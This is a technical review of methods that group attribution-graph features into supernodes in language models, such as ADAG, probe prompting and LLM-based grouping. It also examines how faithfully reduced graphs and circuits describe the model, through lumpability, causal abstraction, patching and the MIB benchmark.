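Arora and colleagues compared descriptions written by software with those written by a human expert for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the software's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the software's 0.812. However, the software wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the best score, an advantage the expert didn't have. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions from them, so it may have been good at interpreting its own wording.

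The final labels are short summaries, and they aren't very stable. The paper labels the same group "not southern capitals" in one table and "not major capitals" in another. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, switching off a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe it as a broad capitals group, which the label doesn't convey.

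### Where did Texas go?

When ADAG used 64 groups for the whole set of questions, several of them affected Llama's answer about Dallas. Switching off "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect.

Arora and colleagues conclude that this matches the earlier hand-made circuit, and the effects are similar. But the hand-made circuit had separate groups for Dallas and Texas. Judging by its label, ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group combines them, and none of the other 24 groups tested on this question has "Texas" in its label. A reader of the automatic diagram would miss the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas, which is the main reason people study this prompt.

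The profiles probably explain why. A Texas neuron in the middle of the model depends on the token "Dallas", just as a Dallas neuron does, and both make "Texas" and "Austin" more likely, so their profiles can be very similar even though one feeds the other. More prompts wouldn't necessarily help, because ADAG averages only over prompts where both neurons appear in the graph. A question about Houston might activate the Texas neuron but not the Dallas neuron, which would be good evidence that they differ, but ADAG would leave that prompt out.

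Grouping worked differently on arithmetic, where the researchers traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama and divided the neurons into 256 groups. The groups included "sums near 42", which is active mostly when the answer is around 40 or 140, and "correct even operand sums", which is active when the sum is even. When the researchers switched off the second group on 18 + 24, the odd answers 41 and 43 had probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%. These odd answers hardly ever appeared among the top five when other groups were off, so the label seems to fit.

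Switching off or doubling any single group didn't change the model's top answer, 42. The model may spread the calculation over so many rough rules that no one group is essential. Alternatively, using 256 groups may separate parts that work together. The researchers changed only one group at a time, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking related prompts

Birardi and Paulo revised probe prompting in June 2026. Their software has a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five similar prompts about them, called probes. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

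The software then records where each feature is most active in each probe. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on the word "is". In the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly on the "the" in "the capital city", so the software labels it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for the word "is".

Fixed rules turn these measurements into roles. The software applies the first rule that fits:

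1. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, is a detector for that word.
2. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks almost entirely on function words, such as "is" or "the", is a "say X" feature. X is a content word within seven tokens, usually the next one.
3. A feature with activity spread over much of the text represents a relationship.
4. Most of the remaining features represent a concept.

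The software groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, and leaves out features whose role or name varies too much between probes. The 458 features it selected for the Dallas prompt fell into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". Unlike ADAG's diagram, this one has separate supernodes for Dallas and Texas, because a probe can mention one without the other.

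Fixed rules let anyone check why a feature ended up in a group. The exact cut-offs matter little, since moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The choice of four roles is harder to defend. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features without the rules, three methods favoured 8, 10 and 13 clusters. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French words to the list.

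Some of the names are probably too specific. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, 29 of which are in different groups in the two graphs. Fifteen of these moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and four moved from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo consider such changes appropriate. But a feature that is active before "Austin" in one set of probes and before "Sacramento" in another more likely promotes capitals in general, and the software names it after whichever capital the probes contain.

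### Can the groups change the answer?

When Birardi and Paulo amplified Dallas features to make the model answer "Austin" for the other 49 states, they compared the automatic and human selections with several controls:

| Dallas features | States redirected, out of 49 | Success rate per attempt | Average features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
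| 100 most influential features | 6 | 12.2% | 100 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 | 2.0% | 200 |
| Human selection with shuffled labels | 0 | 0% | 3.4 |

The last row is called a random control in the paper's main text, but according to the appendix it used the human-picked features with their labels shuffled. This tests the labels more directly than random features would, though imperfectly, because the shuffled sets also had less than a third as much influence as the correctly labelled ones.

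The comparison with the most influential features favours the labelled groups, which had seven chances, one for each combination of the city, state and capital groups. The researchers tried each set of influential features in only one form. Per attempt, the lead of the automatic groups over the 100 most influential features shrinks from 82% against 12% to 30% against 12%.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the influential features kept the labels from the automatic method, so the researchers could try combinations of them too. The 200 most influential features then redirected 82% of states instead of 2%. Choosing a suitable subset therefore matters a lot, and the labels provide a way to do it. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gap, since the shuffled labels also had seven combinations and never worked. A better control would try seven random subsets of the influential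 features.

The researchers then tested swaps between all pairs of states and in three other domains: books (questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears), products (who founded the company that makes a product), and paintings (the painter's first name).

| Domain | Pairs | Best combination for each pair | Best single combination for the domain | All three groups at a fixed strength | Random features |
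|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 31.4% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The third column gives the paper's headline results. For these, the researchers chose the best combination for each pair after seeing the results, and adjusted the strength when a swap failed. Someone using the method on a new prompt wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose. The fourth column is closer to what they could expect after experimenting on similar prompts, and the fifth gives the results without any tuning.

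Random features did much worse, even though several attempts were also made with them. The exact figure for states is doubtful because the paper reports 4.6% for single random sets but 0.7% for the best of three, which should be at least as high. Both figures are far below those for the labelled groups.

A swap can count as a success without the model cleanly switching to the new answer. One swap between paintings counted even though the probability of the target answer, "Claude" (Monet), reached only about 6% and "Georges" (Seurat) remained more likely at most positions. Successful swaps are still better evidence than suppression alone, because almost any large disruption can remove an answer. Random features removed the original answer in 83% of state swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled groups.

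These tests don't show that probe prompting forms better groups than other software. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reported that an early version beat geometric clustering on interpretability measures for two capital-city graphs. The 2026 paper doesn't repeat that comparison and lists the lack of a competing grouping method as a limitation.

### Giving the descriptions to a language model

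Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest approach that would work. First, GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three rounds:

1. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features.
2. It goes through the other features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, starting a new group, or leaving it out.
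3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, moves misplaced features and removes irrelevant groups.

The instructions include many of the judgements that human annotators make. They tell the model to separate features that represent X from those that promote or suppress it, leave out most grammatical features, use names of no more than five words, and judge similarity in relation to the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the model might group several neighbouring states together but keep Texas separate.

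The whole process costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. The low cost allowed Patel and colleagues to annotate 1,000 more graphs.

This software found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. GPT-5 mini could have used its own knowledge to do this, because it saw both the prompt and the likely answers, and it surely knows that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers therefore changed the activity of the groups in the model they were studying. Switching a group off tended to lower the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity tended to raise it, so the groups contain features that affect the answer and don't merely fit the prompt.

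### Do language-model judges favour these groups?

Patel and colleagues evaluated their own groups with the same two tests used on the human-made groups in the 15 annotated Gemma graphs. The judge chooses between descriptions of features in the feature test and between passages that activate the features in the text test.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped | Number of groups |
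|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |

GPT-5 mini both made the groups and judged them, so it might have scored its own groups too highly. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with judges from two other companies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the human groups scored 65.7% on the feature test and the full automatic groups scored 93.3%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 58.3% and 84.9%. On the text test, both models scored the human groups about one percentage point higher. Bias by GPT-5 mini toward its own output therefore can't explain the result.

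Another bias remains because the software forms its groups by comparing written descriptions, and the feature test also asks the judge to match written descriptions. This puts human groups based on similar edges at a disadvantage with any company's judge. The text test relies less on the wording of the descriptions, and the automatic and human groups score nearly equally on it.

Using ungrouped features as the wrong answers also favours larger selections. People left most features ungrouped, so their leftovers probably include many relevant ones, such as a Texas feature the annotator never looked at. After the software sorts every feature, the leftovers are mostly irrelevant and easy to rule out. This may explain much of the rise from 83.1% to 93.4%. The fairest comparison is with the top 50 or 100 features, where the automatic groups are still 14 to 17 points ahead on the feature test but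 level on the text test.

### High scores for uninformative groups

Arithmetic is a clearer example of what these tests miss. Patel and colleagues ran their software on about 200 addition problems, which produced 1,885 groups. When a language model classified the group names, only 12, or about 1%, described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% were variations on "say a number".

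Yet on 20 of these graphs the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Features that respond to the digit 4 belong together, so a judge can easily recognize them, but the group doesn't help explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that their tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything important.

The descriptions are probably a large part of the problem. They come from examples of ordinary text, which also misled Ameisen and colleagues about addition features. ADAG produced more informative names for addition by comparing neurons across 10,000 sums, although it used a different model and neurons instead of transcoder features. Better descriptions might therefore help more than better grouping. The software also ignores edges, layers and token positions, so it can't distinguish an early digit feature from a later one that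 uses the result of a calculation.

Patel and colleagues then tried their software on individual neurons from the same 100 questions about capitals. It put 21.6% of the neurons into groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. However, they gave the software about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, so the neurons included more weak ones. When they gave it about 585 transcoder features on other prompts, it grouped only 35% of them. Neurons may still be harder to group by description. On a question about Burlington, the software found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons.

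### Merging the graph again and again

All these methods produce a single set of groups. But in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (January 2026), Uddin, Alam and Pasha proposed merging a graph repeatedly. The bottom level is the full graph. Spectral clustering merges its nodes into supernodes, then merges those into larger ones, up to a coarse overview.

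The main purpose is to find a circuit quickly. The search starts at the top, where a second neural network estimates which supernodes belong to the circuit. The software opens the promising ones and repeats the process at each level until it reaches individual features. It then removes features one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. The second network has to learn from known circuits, which come from exhaustive searches of small models or from human annotation.

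Uddin and colleagues prove that searching the hierarchy takes at most on the order of n² log n steps for a graph with n nodes, whereas checking every subset takes 2ⁿ steps. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, the search would take roughly ten million steps, compared with a number of steps over 300 digits long for checking every subset.

The bound covers only the time the search takes, leaving out the time needed to build the hierarchy and train the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final circuit is the smallest or the correct one. If the network rejects a supernode that contains an essential feature, the search may never look inside it. Checking every subset is also a weak point of comparison, because standard pruning instead ranks all the nodes after a single matrix inversion.

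The experiments measured how much of the full model's accuracy remained when only the circuit was active. On modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, the method took three minutes to find a 49-node circuit in GPT-2 Small that kept 97% of the accuracy. ACDC took 39 minutes and found a 52-node circuit that kept 95%. In Llama-70B, a 347-node circuit kept 82%. On a test of common-sense reasoning, a 734-node circuit in Llama-7B kept 74%.

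The paper also reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small found a 47-node circuit in four hours. The search can't have checked every subset of the model's features, since those 47 nodes alone have about 140 trillion subsets. This makes it a less reliable standard for judging the new method.

Without the hierarchy, the preserved accuracy fell only from 91% to 89% on arithmetic and from 85% to 81% on factual questions, so the hierarchy seems to help mainly with speed. None of the experiments tested whether a person could understand the intermediate levels or whether the supernodes had meaningful labels. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their largest circuits may be too big to interpret.

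These supernodes may also differ from the ones people make. The method merges nodes with strong edges between them, whereas people usually merge nodes that do the same job. In the small invented Dallas graph from earlier, the strongest edges run from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "capital" to "say a capital". Merging those pairs would leave two boxes that both point to "Austin". This is a reasonable overview of the two routes to the answer, but it hides the steps within each route. The method also has no direct basis for merging three features in the same layer that all respond to "Digital", because there are no edges between them.

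### Learning broad and narrow features together

Another option is to train a dictionary of features that already has several levels of detail, which might make some of this merging unnecessary. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, do this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. With three levels of invented sizes, the training objective would be:

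loss = error with the first 1,000 features + error with the first 10,000 + error with all 100,000 + penalty for activity

The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the input as well as possible on their own, which pushes them towards broad concepts, and later features can add detail. This should reduce feature absorption. If a New York feature isn't available at the first level, the general "US cities" feature has to cover that city too. Researchers could train a transcoder with the same objective, which would be close to the solution Ameisen and colleagues hope for.

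A graph built this way wouldn't necessarily be simpler. It might have more nodes, because broad and narrow features can be active at the same time. A reader could hide everything beyond the first 1,000 features, but the contributions of the hidden features would count as error. The nesting also doesn't specify which narrow features belong to which broad one. A concept that is useful across the training text may be the wrong unit for a particular prompt. For example, a broad "US places" feature wouldn't help someone who wants to see Dallas lead to Texas. None of the grouping studies compared its supernodes with a dictionary of this kind.

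### Who chooses the level of detail?

Each approach leaves the choice of detail to a different person or stage:

| Approach | What sets the level of detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | A number of groups chosen by hand | 64 for state capitals, 256 for addition |
| Probe prompting | The concepts in the probes and the naming rules | 8 groups for the Dallas prompt |
| Language model | Written instructions and the pruning threshold | 8.3 groups on average for about 585 features |
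| Repeated merging | The number of levels and how much each one merges | Several levels for each graph |
| Matryoshka dictionary | Sizes fixed before training | The same levels for every prompt |

ADAG has the most direct control, but the number of groups is set for a whole set of prompts, so many of its 64 groups concern other states and have little to do with Dallas. Changing the number also produces a new clustering, in which each of the 64 smaller groups may not fit inside one of the 16 larger ones. Repeated merging guarantees that they fit, because it forms each level from the groups in the level below.

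When a language model groups the features, showing it more of the graph mostly makes the groups larger. Going from the top 50 features to all of them increased the number of grouped features almost eightfold, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. Someone who wants finer groups would have to change the instructions, which can be tailored to the question in a way that a numeric setting can't. For example, they could ask for separate groups for Texas law and Texas geography.

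In probe prompting, the user can make a similar choice by selecting the probes. Adding a probe about Texas courts might separate legal features from other Texas features, if the naming rules gave the two groups different names. In both cases the user has to know which distinction to ask for.

Users can also choose the final groups themselves. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and exploring their graphs, lets users define groups, connect them and intervene on a whole group at once. They could start with automatic groups and split only the ones that matter to their question, such as ADAG's combined group for Dallas and Texas.

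## When does a reduced graph still describe the model correctly?

A diagram of merged boxes can mislead because merging distorted the graph, or because the graph was already wrong about the model. Comparing the diagram with the full graph can reveal distortions from merging, but finding errors in the full graph requires experiments on the model.

### Paths that merging creates

Suppose "Dallas" feeds a feature about Texas law, a separate feature about Texas cities feeds "Austin", and no edge joins the two features, so "Dallas" has no influence on "Austin" through them. If someone groups both features into a "Texas" supernode, the graph shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". This path looks like the two-step reasoning people hope to find on this prompt, but it exists only because of the merging.

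People who draw large networks, such as maps of the internet, have the same problem. Archambault, Munzner and Auber (2010), in *Tugging Graphs Faster*, give two rules that together guarantee that every path in a merged view also exists in the original network:

- Edge conservation: two boxes have an edge between them if and only if some member of one has an edge to some member of the other.
- Connectivity conservation: the members of each box form a connected network by themselves.

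The "Texas" box breaks the connectivity rule because no edge joins its members. However, the rule doesn't quite suit attribution graphs, whose edges have a direction. If the cities feature fed the law feature, the box would be connected, but there would still be no route from "Dallas" to "Austin" because that edge would run the wrong way.

The rule also forbids some harmless groups. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph can't be connected to one another, but each responds to the word "Digital" and feeds the same later nodes, so the path through their group exists in the full graph. For attribution graphs, a better check is whether the member that receives an input also sends the output, or leads to a member that does.

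Merging can create loops too. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which activates Copenhagen features in later layers. If the features for each place are merged into one box, arrows run in both directions between the boxes, although nothing in the model runs backward. The merged graph hides the layer order, so an alternation between the two places from layer to layer looks like a loop.

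### Effects that cancel inside a box

Suppose one member of a box adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and the other subtracts 2. A single arrow with the sum, +1, makes the box look unimportant. Adding the absolute values gives 5, which makes the box look important but hides the conflict. Separate arrows for +3 and −2 would avoid both problems.

The sum of +1 is correct for this prompt as it stands, but it becomes misleading when something changes only one member. Suppose both members have an activation of 1, and "Dallas" feeds only the member that promotes "Austin". Suppressing "Dallas" switches that member off and leaves an effect of −2. Someone with only the merged diagram would see the box's total activation halve and expect its effect to halve too, from +1 to +0.5, which has the wrong sign.

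This is a good reason to group only features that push later nodes in the same direction, as Ameisen and colleagues generally try to do. But grouping this way doesn't remove the problem. If the effects were +3 and +0.1, and "Dallas" fed only the weaker member, suppressing "Dallas" would again halve the box's activation but hardly change its effect on "Austin".

### When merged influence stays exact

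Probability theory has an exact condition for merging states of a Markov chain without this kind of error. A Markov chain is a process that jumps from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The influence calculation has the same form. A walk starts at "Austin" and steps backward through the graph, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until it reaches a token or an error node. A node's influence on "Austin" is the probability that the walk passes through it.

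John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell called a Markov chain lumpable if all the states in each group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. An attribution graph meets this condition when all the members of each box take the same share of their input from each of the other boxes. The merged graph then gives the exact influence for every box.

For example, suppose two Texas features both take 70% of their input from "Dallas" and 30% from "state". Whichever one feeds "Austin", 70% of the support it passes on comes from "Dallas". Now suppose the first takes all its input from "Dallas", the second takes all of its from "state", and only the second feeds "Austin". If the software averages their inputs, the diagram shows half of the support that "Texas" gives to "Austin" as coming from "Dallas", when none of it does.

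Real groups will rarely meet this condition exactly, and some can break it without harm. In the earlier example of an early and a late Texas feature, the early one took 0.8 of its input directly from "Dallas" and the late one only 0.1. But the late feature took its other 0.9 from the early one, so tracing all its input back to "Dallas" gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, almost the same as the early feature's 0.8. A large difference that remains after tracing back is a better reason to split a box than a difference in direct input.

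Lumpability also doesn't constrain the signs of effects, because influence doesn't include them. A box can meet the condition exactly and still contain effects of +3 and −2.

### Intervening before or after summarizing

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. It requires that intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and then making the matching intervention on the summary. The box with effects of +3 and −2 fails this requirement when someone suppresses "Dallas", because the detailed graph gives −2 and the summary gives +0.5.

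*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and breaks a common form of it into three operations. Marginalization removes a variable and joins its inputs directly to its outputs. Variable merge combines several variables into one, as a supernode does. Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same, for example by recording only whether "Texas" is on or off.

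Pruning a node loses more information than marginalizing it. In the small Dallas graph, "Dallas" supplies 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly and 0.4 through "Texas". Marginalizing "Texas" would leave an edge of 0.5 from "Dallas" to "Austin", whereas pruning it leaves only the 0.1. Both hide the intermediate step, but marginalization keeps the total effect of "Dallas" correct. However, marginalization can add many edges, since replacing a node with ten inputs and ten outputs can take a hundred.

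An interchange intervention tests an abstraction by copying a value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of carrying the one in addition. Computing 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, gives 32 instead of 42. The researchers then copy the activations that supposedly represent the carry from the language model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also answers 32, the result supports the abstraction.

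Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the simple model is an exact abstraction, and a lower figure measures how good an approximation it is.

The best accuracy for the carry at any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 (2B), compared with 99% or more in both models for a variable that held the chosen answer to a multiple-choice science question. The low accuracy for the carry may mean that it is stored somewhere the methods didn't test, or that these models add without carrying. The second explanation would fit Ameisen and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths.

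### What constrained patching can test

Interventions on cross-layer features are harder to set up because each feature writes to many layers. Adding a feature's changed contribution at every layer could count its effect twice. For example, the MLP in layer 3 may already respond to the change in layer 2, and the software would then also add the feature's own contribution to layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from the normal run, adjust them for the change in the feature, and hold them at those values throughout the range. The model then runs normally from the end of the range, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

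Effects therefore can't build up inside the range. If the researchers change a layer-1 feature and the range ends at layer 5, the input to a layer-3 feature may change, but the fixed MLP outputs block at least part of the resulting effects. An alternative called iterative patching recalculates the features within the range, so effects can spread. But it passes activations through the transcoder repeatedly, and errors can cascade.

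As in the earlier tests of influence, attention is frozen, so if the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, and is certain to if the range ends at B's layer. The real test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts, because these later effects depend on the original model's MLPs.

If suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" in an experiment like this on the Dallas prompt, we would learn very little. A fall in the probability of "Austin" would be better evidence, particularly if it happened through "say Austin" features several layers later.

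Weak or absent effects can also be informative. The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less, as expected if the paths are largely separate.

Changing the range of layers can show which layers a path runs through. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13. Beyond that layer, they expected the effect to shrink because the fixed outputs would start to block those groups. They saw the effect shrink when the range covered the later layers.

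### Freedom in choosing layers and strengths

In the addition experiments on 36 + 59, suppressing the "6" features gave the expected 98, but suppressing the "9" features gave 91 instead of 92. The diagram is therefore not an exact account of the last digit. The results do support a coarser account, in which one path determines the last digit and others determine the approximate size, because the answer stayed in the nineties both times. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number also supports this account, since it did not change the last-digit path.

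"Suppressing" here means setting each feature to the negative of its original activation. A transcoder feature can't have a negative activation, so this puts the model in a state the transcoder could never represent. Ameisen and colleagues often have to do this because setting features to zero doesn't change the answer enough. When they switch on a feature from another prompt, they often use an activation well above its usual level, whereas a true interchange intervention would copy the recorded value. They suspect they need these strengths because their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

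Researchers also get more chances to find an effect if they can pick the range of layers where it is largest. Testing ten ranges at four strengths, for example, would give them 40 chances. A positive result would then be good evidence that the group can influence the answer, but weak evidence of how much it normally does.

Researchers who intervene on neurons can also choose the strength of the intervention. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues chose a strength between −4 and 4 times the original activation for each group. They ran a stricter test on a single "say a capital" neuron, varying it only between zero and twice its original activation on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. Because they changed only one neuron, there was also no group effect that could hide a neuron that didn't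 belong.

Group experiments would be more convincing if researchers fixed the range and strength in advance. It would also help to give a control group the same number of attempts, as Birardi and Paulo did when they shuffled the labels on their features.

### How closely the replacement model follows the original

Even a perfect summary of a graph can be no more accurate than the local replacement model behind it. This model matches the original exactly on the undisturbed prompt, so to test it, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared how their activations changed. They disturbed one token position at a time by changing an earlier feature, pushing the residual stream in the direction that activates a feature, or pushing it in a random direction. They kept attention frozen in both models.

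One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The change in the replacement model was therefore probably about the right size at this point, and its error was mainly in direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the size can end up completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model rescales its residual stream in response to a disturbance, while the local replacement model freezes its rescaling factors.

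Larger transcoders did not predict the effects of interventions more accurately. The largest ones were slightly less accurate about the direction of the changes and made worse errors about their magnitude. Since larger transcoders get better completeness and replacement scores, a graph with better scores may predict the effects of interventions slightly less well. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error than cross-layer transcoders one layer after the perturbation, but among the largest transcoders, errors built up slightly faster in the per-layer ones.

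Validation is difficult because constrained patching can really test only the later effects, which the replacement model predicts worst. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their mostly successful case studies. The case studies may have succeeded partly because they required only that the right groups change in the right direction. An arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" can meet that requirement even if its size is a poor guide to how far the probability of "Austin" would fall without "Texas".

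### Older meanings of faithfulness and completeness

Researchers tested circuits before attribution graphs existed, and they used "completeness" for something quite different. Their usual method is ablation, which replaces the activations of some parts of the model with neutral values, such as averages over a dataset. To score a circuit, they measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. They take this measurement, m, in the full model, with only the circuit running normally, with only the rest of the model running normally, and with everything ablated:

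faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

completeness = (m(rest only) − m(all ablated)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Suppose the full model's preference is 5, and it falls to 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 2, completeness is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0 because nothing outside it can do the task.

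| Score | What it measures | Requires running the altered model | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph completeness | Share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for | No | 1 |
| Graph replacement | Share of the output that the graph traces back to the prompt | No | 1 |
| Ablation faithfulness | How much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone | Yes | 1 |
| Ablation completeness | How much of the behaviour remains without the circuit | Yes | 0 |

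The scores can disagree when a model has a backup route to an answer. Suppose two routes can each produce "Austin" on their own. A circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but the worst possible ablation completeness, also 1, because the other route still gives the answer when the circuit is ablated. If an attribution graph credits the two routes equally, a reduced graph with only one of them has a replacement score of at most 0.5.

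Ablation has the advantage of testing the original model, but the results depend on which values replace the ablated activations. One option is to use activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. Mueller and colleagues used such values to test circuits in GPT-2 Small on the task of working out which of two people received something. On their scale, where 0 is best, circuits found with the same kind of replacement scored 0.03, and those found with averages scored 0.29. Part of this gap is expected because the first set of circuits was found under the same conditions as the test.

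Faithfulness can also rise above 1 if a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. On the same task in Gemma 2, one method's circuits averaged 3.2, so they favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. They would be useful for finding the parts that help, but they describe the whole computation poorly. MIB therefore uses separate scores for how well a circuit performs and how closely it behaves like the model, and calls the second the circuit-model distance.

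### How small can a circuit be?

The circuit-model distance is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, taken over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. These edges join whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much larger units than features. The table shows results for three of the tested combinations.

| Way of ranking parts | Giving task, GPT-2 Small | Giving task, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B |
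|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, by estimated effect | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Whole nodes, by estimated effect | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Edges, by similarity of activations | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Choosing edges works much better than choosing whole nodes. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes reaches the limit on edges by including connections that the task may not need.

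The low distances are weaker evidence about small circuits than they seem, because large sizes dominate the average. Random circuits score about 0.75, which is the expected score if even a random half of the edges recovers none of the model's behavior. By the same arithmetic, a method could score about 0.03 even if its circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 2% of the edges. Circuits small enough to read may well fall in that range.

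The benchmark also shows that testing edges one by one isn't always reliable. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked an edge from the circuit above one outside it. The best method did so 81% of the time. Ablating each edge separately, which measures its effect exactly, scored 28%, worse than the 44% for random rankings. The researchers had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may explain some of the failure. But they also point out that the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once, which is what pruning does.

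Circuits for a whole task average over many prompts, so effects can also cancel between prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. One team noticed that some edges helped the right answer on some samples and hurt it on others, and filtered these edges out. Together with other changes to how the team selected edges, this reduced the distance for GPT-2 Small from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, the team's circuits did worse than a standard method, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14.

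Another team removed the effect of one complete path at a time instead of one edge, which is closer to what detecting a false path requires. This method matched the best distance on GPT-2 Small, 0.02, but scored 0.57 on the same task in the small model Qwen 2.5.

When the nodes are neurons, preserving a behaviour takes far more edges than nodes. About 200 neurons were enough on the subject-verb agreement test, but when Arora and colleagues pruned the edges between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many edges is unreadable, although a list of 200 neurons is just about readable. Edges that measured only direct effects worked better than edges that also included effects through other neurons.

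Each of these circuits only has to preserve a choice between two answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by comparing the probabilities of every possible next token. They used 5,000 short Wikipedia passages and ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each passage, their method, s-Trace, starts at the output and works backward, always adding the available edge that makes up the largest share of its target's input. They stopped it at 26 sizes and set all the other edges to zero.

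About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the circuits reproduced 40% to 60% of the probability, and reproducing more took about ten times as many edges. A typical model with a 100-token input has about 5 million edges, so 0.1% is roughly 5,000 edges and 1% is roughly 50,000. Uncertain predictions and rare words tended to need more.

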